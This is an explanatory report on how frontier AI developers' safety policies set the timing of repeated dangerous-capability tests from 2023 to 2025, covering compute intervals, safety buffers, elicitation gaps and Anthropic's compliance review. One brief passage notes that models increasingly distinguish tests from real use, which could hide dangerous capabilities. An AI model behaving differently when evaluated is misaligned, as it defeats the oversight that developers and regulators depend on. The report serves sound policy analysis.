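# How AI developers applied their re-testing clauses to frontier releases, 2023 to 2025

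## Why developers promised to test their models again

A re-evaluation clause is a rule in an AI developer's safety policy that sets when the developer must repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers adopted these clauses out of worry that a model which looked safe in one round of tests may be more capable by the next. An interval clause applies after a fixed increase in computing power or a fixed length of time. A surprise clause applies when a model improves more than its developer expected, or more than earlier models did. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, set out the first re-evaluation clause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in September 2023. OpenAI (2023), the developer of ChatGPT, followed in December with the *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in May 2024.

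### Frontier models and dangerous-capability tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write essays, produce computer code and answer questions about chemistry. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

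Engineers train a model by running enormous numbers of examples through a network of adjustable connections, while an algorithm strengthens or weakens those connections until the output improves. These connection strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. Because engineers do not write the model's abilities in by hand, no specification lists what it can do. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, as Bengio and colleagues note, so developers have to test for them.

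A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could cause catastrophic harm or seriously help someone who wants to. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, first proposed frontier safety policies and compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some tests are quick, such as a multiple-choice quiz on hazardous biology that Anthropic planned to use as a first screen. Others, such as uplift trials, take weeks. In an uplift trial, evaluators give the model to one group, withhold it from another with similar training, and compare how far each gets with a task.

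The results matter because of capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls these Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and one of its first was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The safeguards include securing the model's weights against theft and controlling how the model is used, for example with filters that block dangerous requests.

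### Why one test before release may not be enough

A model's weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist, so a developer that tests only the finished model, shortly before release, learns about the risk of theft too late. Anthropic therefore wanted to test models during training and stop before they became too capable for the security protecting them. But thorough tests are slow and hard to run on a half-trained model, so a model can pass a capability threshold before anyone notices.

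A model's abilities also grow after training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys the ways people improve an existing model. They write better prompts, teach the model to use tools such as a web browser, or build scaffolding, which is software that organises the model's work on a long task. They also pick the best of many attempts, or fine-tune the model with a short extra round of training on selected data.

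To compare these techniques, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training computing power (compute) would give the same improvement. Suppose a technique raises the score of a model trained with compute *C*, and a model without the technique would need compute *C′* to match that score. The technique's gain is then *C′/C*. Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Simply prompting a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks.

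Those figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that favored their own techniques, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. The general point has held up well, though. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra compute when models are used.

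A model's score can rise even if the model stays the same, because testers get better at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. For instance, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a bioweapons test even though it has the knowledge. OpenAI therefore promised to test "worst known case" versions of its models, fine-tuned for the misuse in question and without safeguards. Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

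It is clearer now than in 2023 how much the set-up of a test affects its results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens (fragments of text) to work with than testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, increasing the limit from one million to ten million tokens raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points on average, though this average comes from just 12 problems and models differed widely. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, but only about 0.3 points on a medical and a software benchmark. On a set of hacking exercises, which bear more directly on dangerous capabilities, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test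 with a fixed budget may understate their abilities more than those of older models.

Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this could let a dangerous capability go undetected. For all these reasons, a low score is best read as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and one that will go out of date.

### Measuring growth and leaving a margin

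To apply an interval clause, a developer needs to measure how much a model has improved since its last test. One such measure is effective compute, which, unlike raw compute, includes gains from better methods. It expresses an improvement in performance as the multiple of training compute that would have produced it with older methods. If a developer doubles its compute and also finds a technique that makes each unit twice as effective, effective compute grows fourfold. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through general measures of performance, such as how well a model predicts unfamiliar text.

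In *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, Albergotti (2024) reported for Semafor that the company would re-test its models whenever the compute used in training grew sixfold. But under the framework, better algorithms also count towards the sixfold increase, and the company was only "aiming" to re-test at that interval.

Effective compute can also miss a gain in a single ability. Teaching a model to use a calculator improves its arithmetic and little else, and connecting it to laboratory equipment could similarly raise one dangerous ability without improving general performance. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added a calendar interval for re-testing, to detect gains from fine-tuning and tools since the last round of tests.

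There is still a gap between one test and the next. Suppose someone running a bath checks it every few minutes, and the water can rise 4 centimetres between checks. If they wait until the water reaches the rim before turning off the tap, the bath may well overflow between checks. So they draw a line 6 centimetres below the rim and turn off the tap the first time they find the water at or above it. At worst, the water was just under the line at the previous check and has since risen 4 centimetres, which leaves 2 centimetres below the rim.

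The 6 centimetres represent the safety buffer, which is the distance, usually in effective compute, between the score that raises a warning and the capability threshold. Anthropic used the same numbers as multiples, with a 6x buffer and a test at every 4x. If a model fell just short of the warning score at one test, it would still need 1.5 times its effective compute at the next test to reach the threshold. In practice, the buffer takes the form of a lenient pass mark. When Anthropic tested whether a model could act autonomously, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in one attempt out of ten, and passing half the tasks was enough to raise the warning.

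The safety buffer is large enough only if capabilities grow at the expected rate, which is why there are re-testing clauses for unexpected gains. The buffer calculation also assumes that tests measure capabilities accurately. If weak elicitation makes a model seem less capable than it is, part of the buffer has already been used up.

### Three voluntary policies

No law required the companies to write these policies, which METR describes as voluntary from the start. OpenAI presented its framework as one way of meeting the voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to adopt similar protocols. By March 2025, twelve companies had published one, and nine of those policies covered when or how often to test. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most here because they came first and governed many of the most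 capable models of the period.

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological material. Each level sets the precautions required for a given degree of dangerous capability, and Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became too capable for the precautions it had in place. OpenAI graded its models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind paired its CCLs with "early warning evaluations", tests meant to give notice before a model reaches a CCL.

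In all three cases the company judged its own compliance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, would report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults on changes to the policy. OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, would make decisions on the advice of an internal group, and the board could reverse them. OpenAI also promised independent audits, but left their timing to the internal group, company leadership and the board. Google DeepMind said only that it would explore how to involve outside parties.

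In *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. The comparison is fair as to testing, but an aircraft maker also needs a certificate from a public authority, and the 2023 policy had no equivalent requirement.

The companies openly described their commitments as provisional. Anthropic called its own a "current best guess". *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) gave early 2025 as the target for full implementation, so it would be unfair to judge Google DeepMind's 2024 releases as if the framework were already fully in operation. The texts have also kept changing, so a release has to be judged against the version in force on its date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.0, and Google DeepMind (2025) has since amended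 its framework to version 3.1.

### Four events that are easy to confuse

A claim that a company "triggered its safety policy" could refer to any of four events, and evidence that one happened is often poor evidence that another did.

| Event | What happens | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| A clause applies | Growth, elapsed time or a surprise meets the condition in the policy | The developer, which holds the measurements |
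| A test takes place | Evaluators run dangerous-capability tests on a particular version of the model | The developer and any outside testers it invites |
| A result leads to a decision | Managers add safeguards, pause, change the tests or carry on | The developer; outsiders see what it announces |
| A report comes out | The developer publishes an account of the tests or the decision | Everyone |

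A developer that runs no test when a re-testing clause applies has breached the clause. Testing when no clause applies is harmless, but it can confuse readers of a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. A developer may test every major model routinely, so the results in the card do not show that a clause prompted the tests.

A test result also does not determine what happens next. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could continue training a model that reached the warning score if the next level of security was ready. Otherwise, it would pause and investigate, and might conclude either that the model was close to the threshold or that the test had been too cautious and needed replacing. Developers can also act without a clear result. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help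 novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards were precautions and do not establish that any of the models had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic promised to share test results after release "where possible", sometimes with a delay. A report published two months after a model's release may therefore describe tests run well before the release, and a missing report does not prove that no tests were run.

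With these events kept separate, we can ask whether the developers followed their re-testing clauses from 2023 to 2025, and whether testing under any clause revealed something unexpected.

Answering the first question requires knowing when a clause applied and when the test took place. Answering the second also requires knowing whether the clause caused the test, whether the test found a dangerous ability, and whether that finding contradicted what the developer believed beforehand. Anthropic committed to forecasting each model's capabilities before training it, but the forecasts were for internal readers such as executives and the board. Without them, an outsider can hardly tell whether a result surprised the company or was one it had planned for.

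Anthropic's 2023 policy describes a clear hypothetical case, in which the company discovers that a model already on sale can do what earlier, weaker tests had suggested it could not. The company would then stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious danger.

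## What the written clauses required

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each introduced numerical testing intervals between September 2023 and May 2024, but only Anthropic still had one at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) replaced its figures with the word "regularly" in February 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), issued that April, has no compute interval in its rules on what to test. Anthropic dropped its compute figure when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

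| Policy | Date | When the company would test again | Buffer or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, including during training, and every 3 months | 6x buffer |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | When a model is "notably more capable": 4x effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. Also at the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion | Decision "ideally" within about a month; no fixed buffer |
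| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No test interval; a Risk Report every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for some models | 30 days for certain internal models |
| OpenAI, beta version | 18 December 2023 | "Continually", including at any increase above 2x in effective compute or a "major algorithmic breakthrough" | Monthly internal report |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Every frontier model meant for external release, and updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains | Before deployment |
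| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | "Aiming" at every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Buffer of 6x or 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | "Regularly", and for models that could show an "exceptional increase" | Adjustable alert threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | At first external deployment, then for versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Adjustable alert threshold |
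| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | As in 3.0, but only if the gain could also undermine the case that the risks are acceptable | Adjustable alert threshold |

### Anthropic's fixed intervals

Under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to test for the next safety level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months, even if it had done no new training. Anthropic expected that higher safety levels might need more frequent testing, such as after every twofold increase. It did not specify whether the three-month rule covered every model on sale or only the newest.

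If Anthropic had to pause training because a model reached the warning score too early, the next step depended on what its investigation found:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one and amend the policy before training resumed.
- If the model was close to the next safety level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
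- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights immediately. Senior staff, including the chief executive, would then decide whether to delete them.

A re-test could stop a very expensive training run. Replacing a faulty test was slow because Anthropic's board had to approve any amendment to the policy. Anthropic later gave this as a reason to stop naming specific tests in the policy, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

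### "Notably more capable"

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had staff first do a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic's term for the full set of dangerous-capability tests. A model qualified if it showed at least 4x the effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had built up. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also call for a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

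Anthropic measured the 4x increase in effective compute from the last fully assessed model, so on paper, small steps could not add up unnoticed. Suppose a company releases six updates, each with 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before. No update comes near 4x its immediate predecessor, but the sixth has 4.8 times the effective compute of the original model.

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Testers would map the likely routes to catastrophe, test versions of the model without safety training, and try to elicit capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could. They would also informally forecast how far scores might rise before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that the model was unlikely to reach the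 threshold, it would treat the model as though it had crossed it. This rule later mattered for precautionary activation.

The tests and the resulting decision "should ideally be concluded within about a month" of the model becoming notably more capable. The words "ideally" and "about" make this a target, so a company that took six weeks would have missed it without clearly breaking the policy.

Anthropic lengthened version 1.0's three-month testing interval because, it said, the interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods. A late evaluation, which Anthropic disclosed in its review of its own compliance, also contributed to the change. Anthropic also dropped the fixed 6x buffer, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. Both reasons are sensible, since a hurried test with poor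 elicitation may give false comfort. But Anthropic made both changes at the same time, and each left more room for a model to pass a threshold between tests. As a partial replacement, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit a model just below a threshold to less than 4x further growth.

Anthropic revised the policy again in March and May 2025. The change log in its current policy lists no change to the testing interval in either revision, so the October 2024 rule applied to its releases until February 2026.

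### OpenAI's move from growth to releases

OpenAI had the shortest compute interval of the three companies. In 2023 it promised to run its tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included testing after any increase of more than 2x in effective compute or any "major algorithmic breakthrough". The second condition could apply to a new method before anyone had measured its effect on a model.

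OpenAI's re-testing clause set no calendar interval, so a model that stayed unchanged after release had no due date for its next test. Instead, the Preparedness team was to send OpenAI's leadership and board a monthly report on catastrophic risks, which it could write without running new tests.

The general promise is also circular if taken literally, because a developer has to test a model's dangerous capabilities to know whether they have changed by a non-trivial amount. The 2x figure avoided this problem by giving staff a different measure to track.

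The 2025 framework is organised around releases. It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards do not already address. OpenAI gave four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agentic system (one that acts with some independence), including significant internal ones, that substantially advances the frontier of capability
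- any significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, that leaves the earlier reports on it out of date
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A distilled model is usually a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. OpenAI added in a footnote that models derived from a model below its "High" threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there was reason to believe that capability had increased significantly.

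The fourth example, OpenAI's surprise clause, covers an incremental update only if the gain it brings is both significant and unexpected, so it does not cover a large gain that OpenAI expected. The general rule might still cover that gain, because an expected gain can also bring a model within plausible reach of a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, decides unclear cases.

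Testing during training became conditional as well. OpenAI would select a checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) for testing if the company's forecasts and threat models suggested that the model could pose a severe risk before release. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to test checkpoints periodically, without this condition.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for changing its approach. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A rule tied to training would miss some of those improvements. OpenAI therefore built automated "scalable evaluations" for every covered model, each with a preset score that indicates a possible threshold crossing. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour),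 would check whether the automated tests measured the right things. Automation makes frequent testing easier, but OpenAI did not replace the 2x rule with another number.

### Google DeepMind's firmer verbs and vaguer dates

Google DeepMind's first framework gave figures for when to re-test models, but the company was only "aiming" to meet them. It estimated that a 6x increase corresponded roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. If a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests.

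Google DeepMind released version 2.0 in February 2025, around when it had hoped to have the first version fully working. The company now said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any of them that could indicate "an exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models". The main text gives no figure for either condition.

In the same version, Google DeepMind introduced the alert threshold, a test result which warns that a CCL may be reached before the next round of tests. The company could test more often, or move the alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggested that the safety buffer was "no longer adequate". This is sensible because a buffer designed for slow progress may be too small when progress speeds up. But the framework uses the word "may", so Google DeepMind did not commit to testing sooner.

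By September 2025 the verb was simply "conduct". Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind conducts a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It conducts another for a later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. To check whether a version qualifies, staff look at general tests of coding, reasoning and other abilities, which they may run on several candidates after a training run. Google DeepMind's stated reason for re-testing is that a material change may undermine the earlier argument that the model's risks were acceptable.

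Over sixteen months, the commitment to test became firmer, but its timing became less exact. The new rule is easier for outsiders to check for first releases, since release dates are public, but harder to check for updates, because only the company sees the full comparison between versions.

### Why a compute interval is partly a test of progress

Developers infer effective compute from a model's performance rather than measuring it directly. Anthropic's example of a measure was a model's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts unfamiliar text. Google DeepMind defined effective compute as "a measure of the performance of a foundation model". Anthropic's 2024 version defined a model as notably better on automated tests if it met the 4x condition.

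The method relies on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more compute. Engineers train several models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and fit a curve through the results. They measure a new model's performance and find the point on the curve that matches it. The compute at that point, divided by the compute of the baseline model, is the increase in effective compute.

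Suppose the curve has the form *L = aC^(−b)*, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants taken from the fit. If the baseline model has loss *L₀* and the new one has loss *L₁*, the increase in effective compute is

*K = (L₀/L₁)^(1/b)*.

If *b* = 0.05, for example, a 4x increase (Anthropic's interval) lowers the loss by 6.7%, and a 6x increase (Google DeepMind's) lowers it by 8.6%. The difference is less than two percentage points, so a small error in the measurement or the curve could change whether a test is due.

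With this way of measuring, if a new training method works far better than expected, the model's performance jumps and the interval clause applies early, even if the company has bought no extra chips. This is an advantage because the interval clause then covers some of the unexpected gains that a surprise clause would cover, though only those that appear in the chosen measure.

Developers also have a lot of freedom in choosing the measure. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mixture of data on subjects such as coding and science, and described the best method as an open research question. Two companies could calculate different multiples for the same model while both following their policies. Developers need not publish their curves, their test data or the weight they give each subject, so outsiders cannot work out when a clause applied, even if they know how many chips a company used.

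### How long the intervals last

Anthropic's 2024 policy includes an estimate that can be used to convert the multiples into months. Between about 2018 and 2024, the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold a year, and post-training improvements another 3-fold, which Anthropic called an "informal estimate". Multiplying the three gives an increase in effective compute of about 35-fold a year, a figure Anthropic used to define a capability threshold for AI research.

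If effective compute grows *r*-fold a year, the time it takes to grow *k*-fold is

*t = 12 × ln k / ln r* months.

With *r* = 35, a 4x increase takes 12 × 1.386 / 3.555, or about 4.7 months. The table gives the other results in months. The second row leaves out post-training improvements, and the third assumes two years' growth in one.

| Growth per year | 1.5x | 2x | 4x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
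| 35x | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 11.8x (no post-training gains) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 35² = 1,225x (twice the pace) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

At the average rate of growth, OpenAI's 2x rule would have required a test about every ten weeks. Anthropic made its buffer larger than its testing interval so that training could continue safely during testing. The buffer exceeded the interval by a factor of 1.5, or about six weeks of growth. If a model had only just missed the warning score in the previous round, Anthropic would have had those six weeks to run the tests and act on the results.

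Google DeepMind's first framework left no such time. With a test every 6x and a buffer of 6x, the remaining factor is 6/6 = 1, so a model that fell just short of the warning score could be at the CCL when the next round of tests began. The same holds for fine-tuning, where both the interval and the buffer were three months. The framework did not set any extra margin, but the actual buffer may have been larger, because Google DeepMind wanted to be "confident" that its tests would give a warning before a model was that close.

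Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required re-testing every three months as well as after every 4x increase in effective compute. At the average growth rate, effective compute increases about 2.4-fold in three months, so the three-month rule would normally have applied first. A company that followed it would have re-tested more than six weeks before reaching the 4x threshold.

The gap between tests became much larger under version 2.0. Anthropic now defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model before fine-tuning, so post-training gains counted only towards the six-month condition. Without those gains, growth is about 11.8-fold a year and reaching 4x takes 6.7 months, so the six-month condition would usually apply first. By then, effective compute including post-training gains would have grown about 5.9-fold since the last comprehensive assessment. After another month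 for testing and a decision, it would have grown about 8-fold, more than the old buffer.

These are averages for the whole field, and no company's models improve that smoothly. Growth can be much faster within a single training run. If a run uses compute at a steady rate and reaches a testing point on day 40, it will have used 1.5 times as much by day 60, leaving less than three weeks for testing instead of six. A company can avoid the problem by pausing the run while it tests, but the buffer was meant to make such pauses unnecessary. The estimate also ends in 2024. If growth has been faster since then, every time in the table is too long, by the same factor as the logarithm of the growth rate has risen.

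### What would count as exceptional or unexpected

A large gain over the previous model is not exceptional in itself. If effective compute ordinarily grows 35-fold a year, a model released six months after its predecessor would have nearly 6x the predecessor's effective compute. Google DeepMind specified a comparison "over previous models" but not how much better a model had to be or over what period.

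The word "unexpectedly" in OpenAI's clause implies a prior expectation. The framework mentions forecasts, but the clause does not specify whose forecast counts or require anyone to write it down before seeing the results. Without a written forecast, people can easily decide afterwards that a gain was roughly what they had expected.

A re-testing clause that depends on surprise will seldom apply to a company that expects very rapid progress, even though a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when someone has predicted it. The better the company's forecasts, the less often the clause applies. This is harmless if the company has used those forecasts to schedule its tests and set its buffers. If it hasn't, an expected leap may go untested for longer than a surprising one.

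The most useful baseline is probably the growth that the safety buffer allows for. A gain would then be exceptional if it could use up the buffer before the next scheduled test. Google DeepMind came close to this idea when it reserved the right to test more often if the buffer was no longer adequate. But it published no buffer and no schedule beyond "regularly", so nobody outside the company could tell when the buffer had become inadequate.

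A clause could also require dangerous-capability tests whenever a model scores above a recorded forecast. For example, the tests would be required if testers predicted that a new model would score between 40% and 50% on a general science test and it scored 65%. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy called for informal forecasts of how a model would do in the next round of tests, but it had no rule for what to do if a model exceeded the forecast, apart from the Responsible Scaling Officer's general discretion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had surprise clauses but did not tie them to a specific forecast.

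Companies can quantify unusual progress. Anthropic's 2024 threshold for "dramatic acceleration" was two years of average progress in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute. By July 2026, Anthropic was comparing the pace of progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest it had seen over at least three model generations. These definitions set a capability threshold and do not determine when to test. Anthropic revised the threshold twice in 2026 and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

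### Other developers' clauses

Few other companies gave figures. One that did was Naver, a South Korean technology company, whose policy METR quoted in its March 2025 comparison of twelve policies. Naver aimed to test its systems every quarter for the risk of losing control of them, or sooner if performance had "increased six times". These figures are close to those in Google DeepMind's first framework. Naver did not explain what would count as a sixfold increase in performance, but it suggested the amount of computing as an indicator.

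Amazon promised to test new frontier models during training and before deployment. It also promised to re-test a deployed model before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The word "could" meant that Amazon would have to re-test if a gain was possible, even without evidence that one had occurred. Amazon still decided which updates were major.

Magic, a start-up that develops AI for writing software, instead set threshold scores on general benchmarks and promised to halt further development if a model exceeded them before adequate dangerous-capability tests were ready. This addresses a problem that the interval clauses don't cover: a test may fall due before anyone has built a good one.

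In a draft policy, xAI said only that it intended to test future models before public release. METR found provisions on the timing or frequency of tests in the policies of Microsoft and G42 as well, but not in those of Meta, Cohere or Nvidia.

### The clauses in 2026 and their legal successors

Anthropic's rewritten policy is built around Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its models and gives its reasons for continuing. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment (an AI system pursuing harmful aims of its own) or automated research.

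Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds above.

The policy gives no multiple for "significantly", and the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes its determination, so a slow determination delays the deadline. The new rules are otherwise easier to check, because anyone can see whether a Risk Report has come out within six months of the last one, whereas only Anthropic could measure a 4x increase in effective compute. The rule for internal models applies even if Anthropic never releases them. A report does not have to rest on a completely new set of tests. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the risks and names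 capability evaluations as an example of how it might do so.

Google DeepMind still ties testing to deployment but has added a second condition for updates. Under version 3.1, a later version of a model needs a full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or is materially better, and if the company believes this could undermine its case for accepting the risks. A much better model may therefore not need a full assessment if Google DeepMind thinks it is still far from any dangerous level. Staff may run light versions of the early warning tests to check this.

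The new version does settle the baseline by having staff compare each update with the last fully assessed checkpoint, which prevents the gradual drift described earlier. It also counts versions as the same model, whatever names they are sold under, if they get most of their basic abilities from the same original training run. Previously, the difference between a new model and an update was largely a matter of interpretation, even though the testing duties depended on it.

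Besides following their own policies, developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As METR quoted the Code in a December 2025 update of its comparison, signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must take measures before proceeding. An old test result is a poor basis for judging these risks if the model has changed since. Signatories also commit to suitable safety measures throughout a model's life, including after release.

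California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them. Each framework must describe how the developer assesses capability thresholds, and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A re-testing clause in such a framework is therefore more than a voluntary promise. But the duty to comply also gives developers a reason to word these clauses loosely, because it is much easier to show that a company missed a test at 4x than that it failed to test "regularly".

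## Anthropic's review of its own compliance

When Anthropic replaced its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024, it also published a short review of how well it had followed the old one, listing four shortfalls. The review gave outsiders a partial view of how the policy had worked, since they never saw the Responsible Scaling Officer's quarterly reports to the board.

| What the 2023 policy required | What Anthropic did | Anthropic's explanation | Remedy |
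|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months | Finished its latest round 3 days late | The extra time improved elicitation | A 6-month interval with a clearer definition |
| Autonomy tests, with five placeholder tasks | Switched to other tasks without amending the policy | The policy was ambiguous and the new tests were stronger | Clearer wording |
| Elicitation close to the best available | Left basic techniques out of some tests | The risk of substantial under-elicitation was low | Systematic tracking of such gaps |
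| A 6x safety buffer | Did not design the tests in one domain to establish it | Current techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence | A note in the new policy, which has no fixed buffer |

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed "minimal risk to the safety of our models", and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) accordingly described the new version as "more flexible and nuanced". The four shortfalls differed a lot in how much they mattered, although a company that loosens a rule after breaking it invites suspicion.

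### Three days late

The missed deadline is the easiest shortfall to measure and probably the least important. Anthropic estimates that effective compute grows 35-fold a year on average. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 35^(3/365), or about 1.03, in three days, and about 2.5-fold over the full three months and three days, well within a 6x buffer. Anthropic could have been almost three months late before growth used up the buffer.

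The three-month rule was meant to catch post-training gains, which Anthropic estimated at threefold a year. At that rate, the gains over the three-day delay come to less than 1%. If the extra time did improve the elicitation, the delay probably made the results more reliable.

### Tests that might not have given a warning

The missing elicitation techniques are more serious because they affect what a test can detect, however punctual it is. Chain-of-thought prompting means telling a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N sampling means keeping the best of *N* attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

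*1 − (1 − p)^N*.

A model that succeeds at one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This helps an attacker who can tell which attempt worked, as attackers often can with computer code. One customer-service test in Anthropic's October 2024 *Model Card Addendum* counts a problem as solved only if every attempt succeeds. Over four attempts, a model with a 50% success rate would meet that standard 6% of the time, but would give an attacker who needs only one success at least one 94% of the time.

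Ordinary benchmarks show how much repeated sampling can add to a model's score. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published in June 2024, gives results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3 Opus, until then Anthropic's most capable model, scored 50.4% with a single answer per question. With five worked examples in the prompt and a majority vote over 32 answers, it scored 59.5%. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% with a single answer, so on this benchmark the examples and voting raised Opus's score about as much as switching to the new model did.

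Davidson and colleagues reported a gain of more than 9x from chain-of-thought prompting on many benchmarks, which exceeds the whole 6x buffer. The gain on a dangerous-capability test could be much smaller and still matter, because three months of average growth would leave only about 2.5x of the buffer to cover any error in elicitation.

In the review, Anthropic described the risk of substantial under-elicitation as low. A critic objected that this was hard to reconcile with leaving out basic techniques. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own evaluations, then said more precisely that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This defence is more plausible, but it depends on knowing how far the models were from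 the thresholds, which Anthropic estimated partly from the same tests.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (March 2024) gives some support to the defence. Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress on the hardest hacking tests. In an uplift trial, people who used Opus without safeguards answered harmful biology questions only slightly more accurately than people with internet search alone. But Opus did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some tests of biological design, which Anthropic took as a sign that it might have under-elicited the model.

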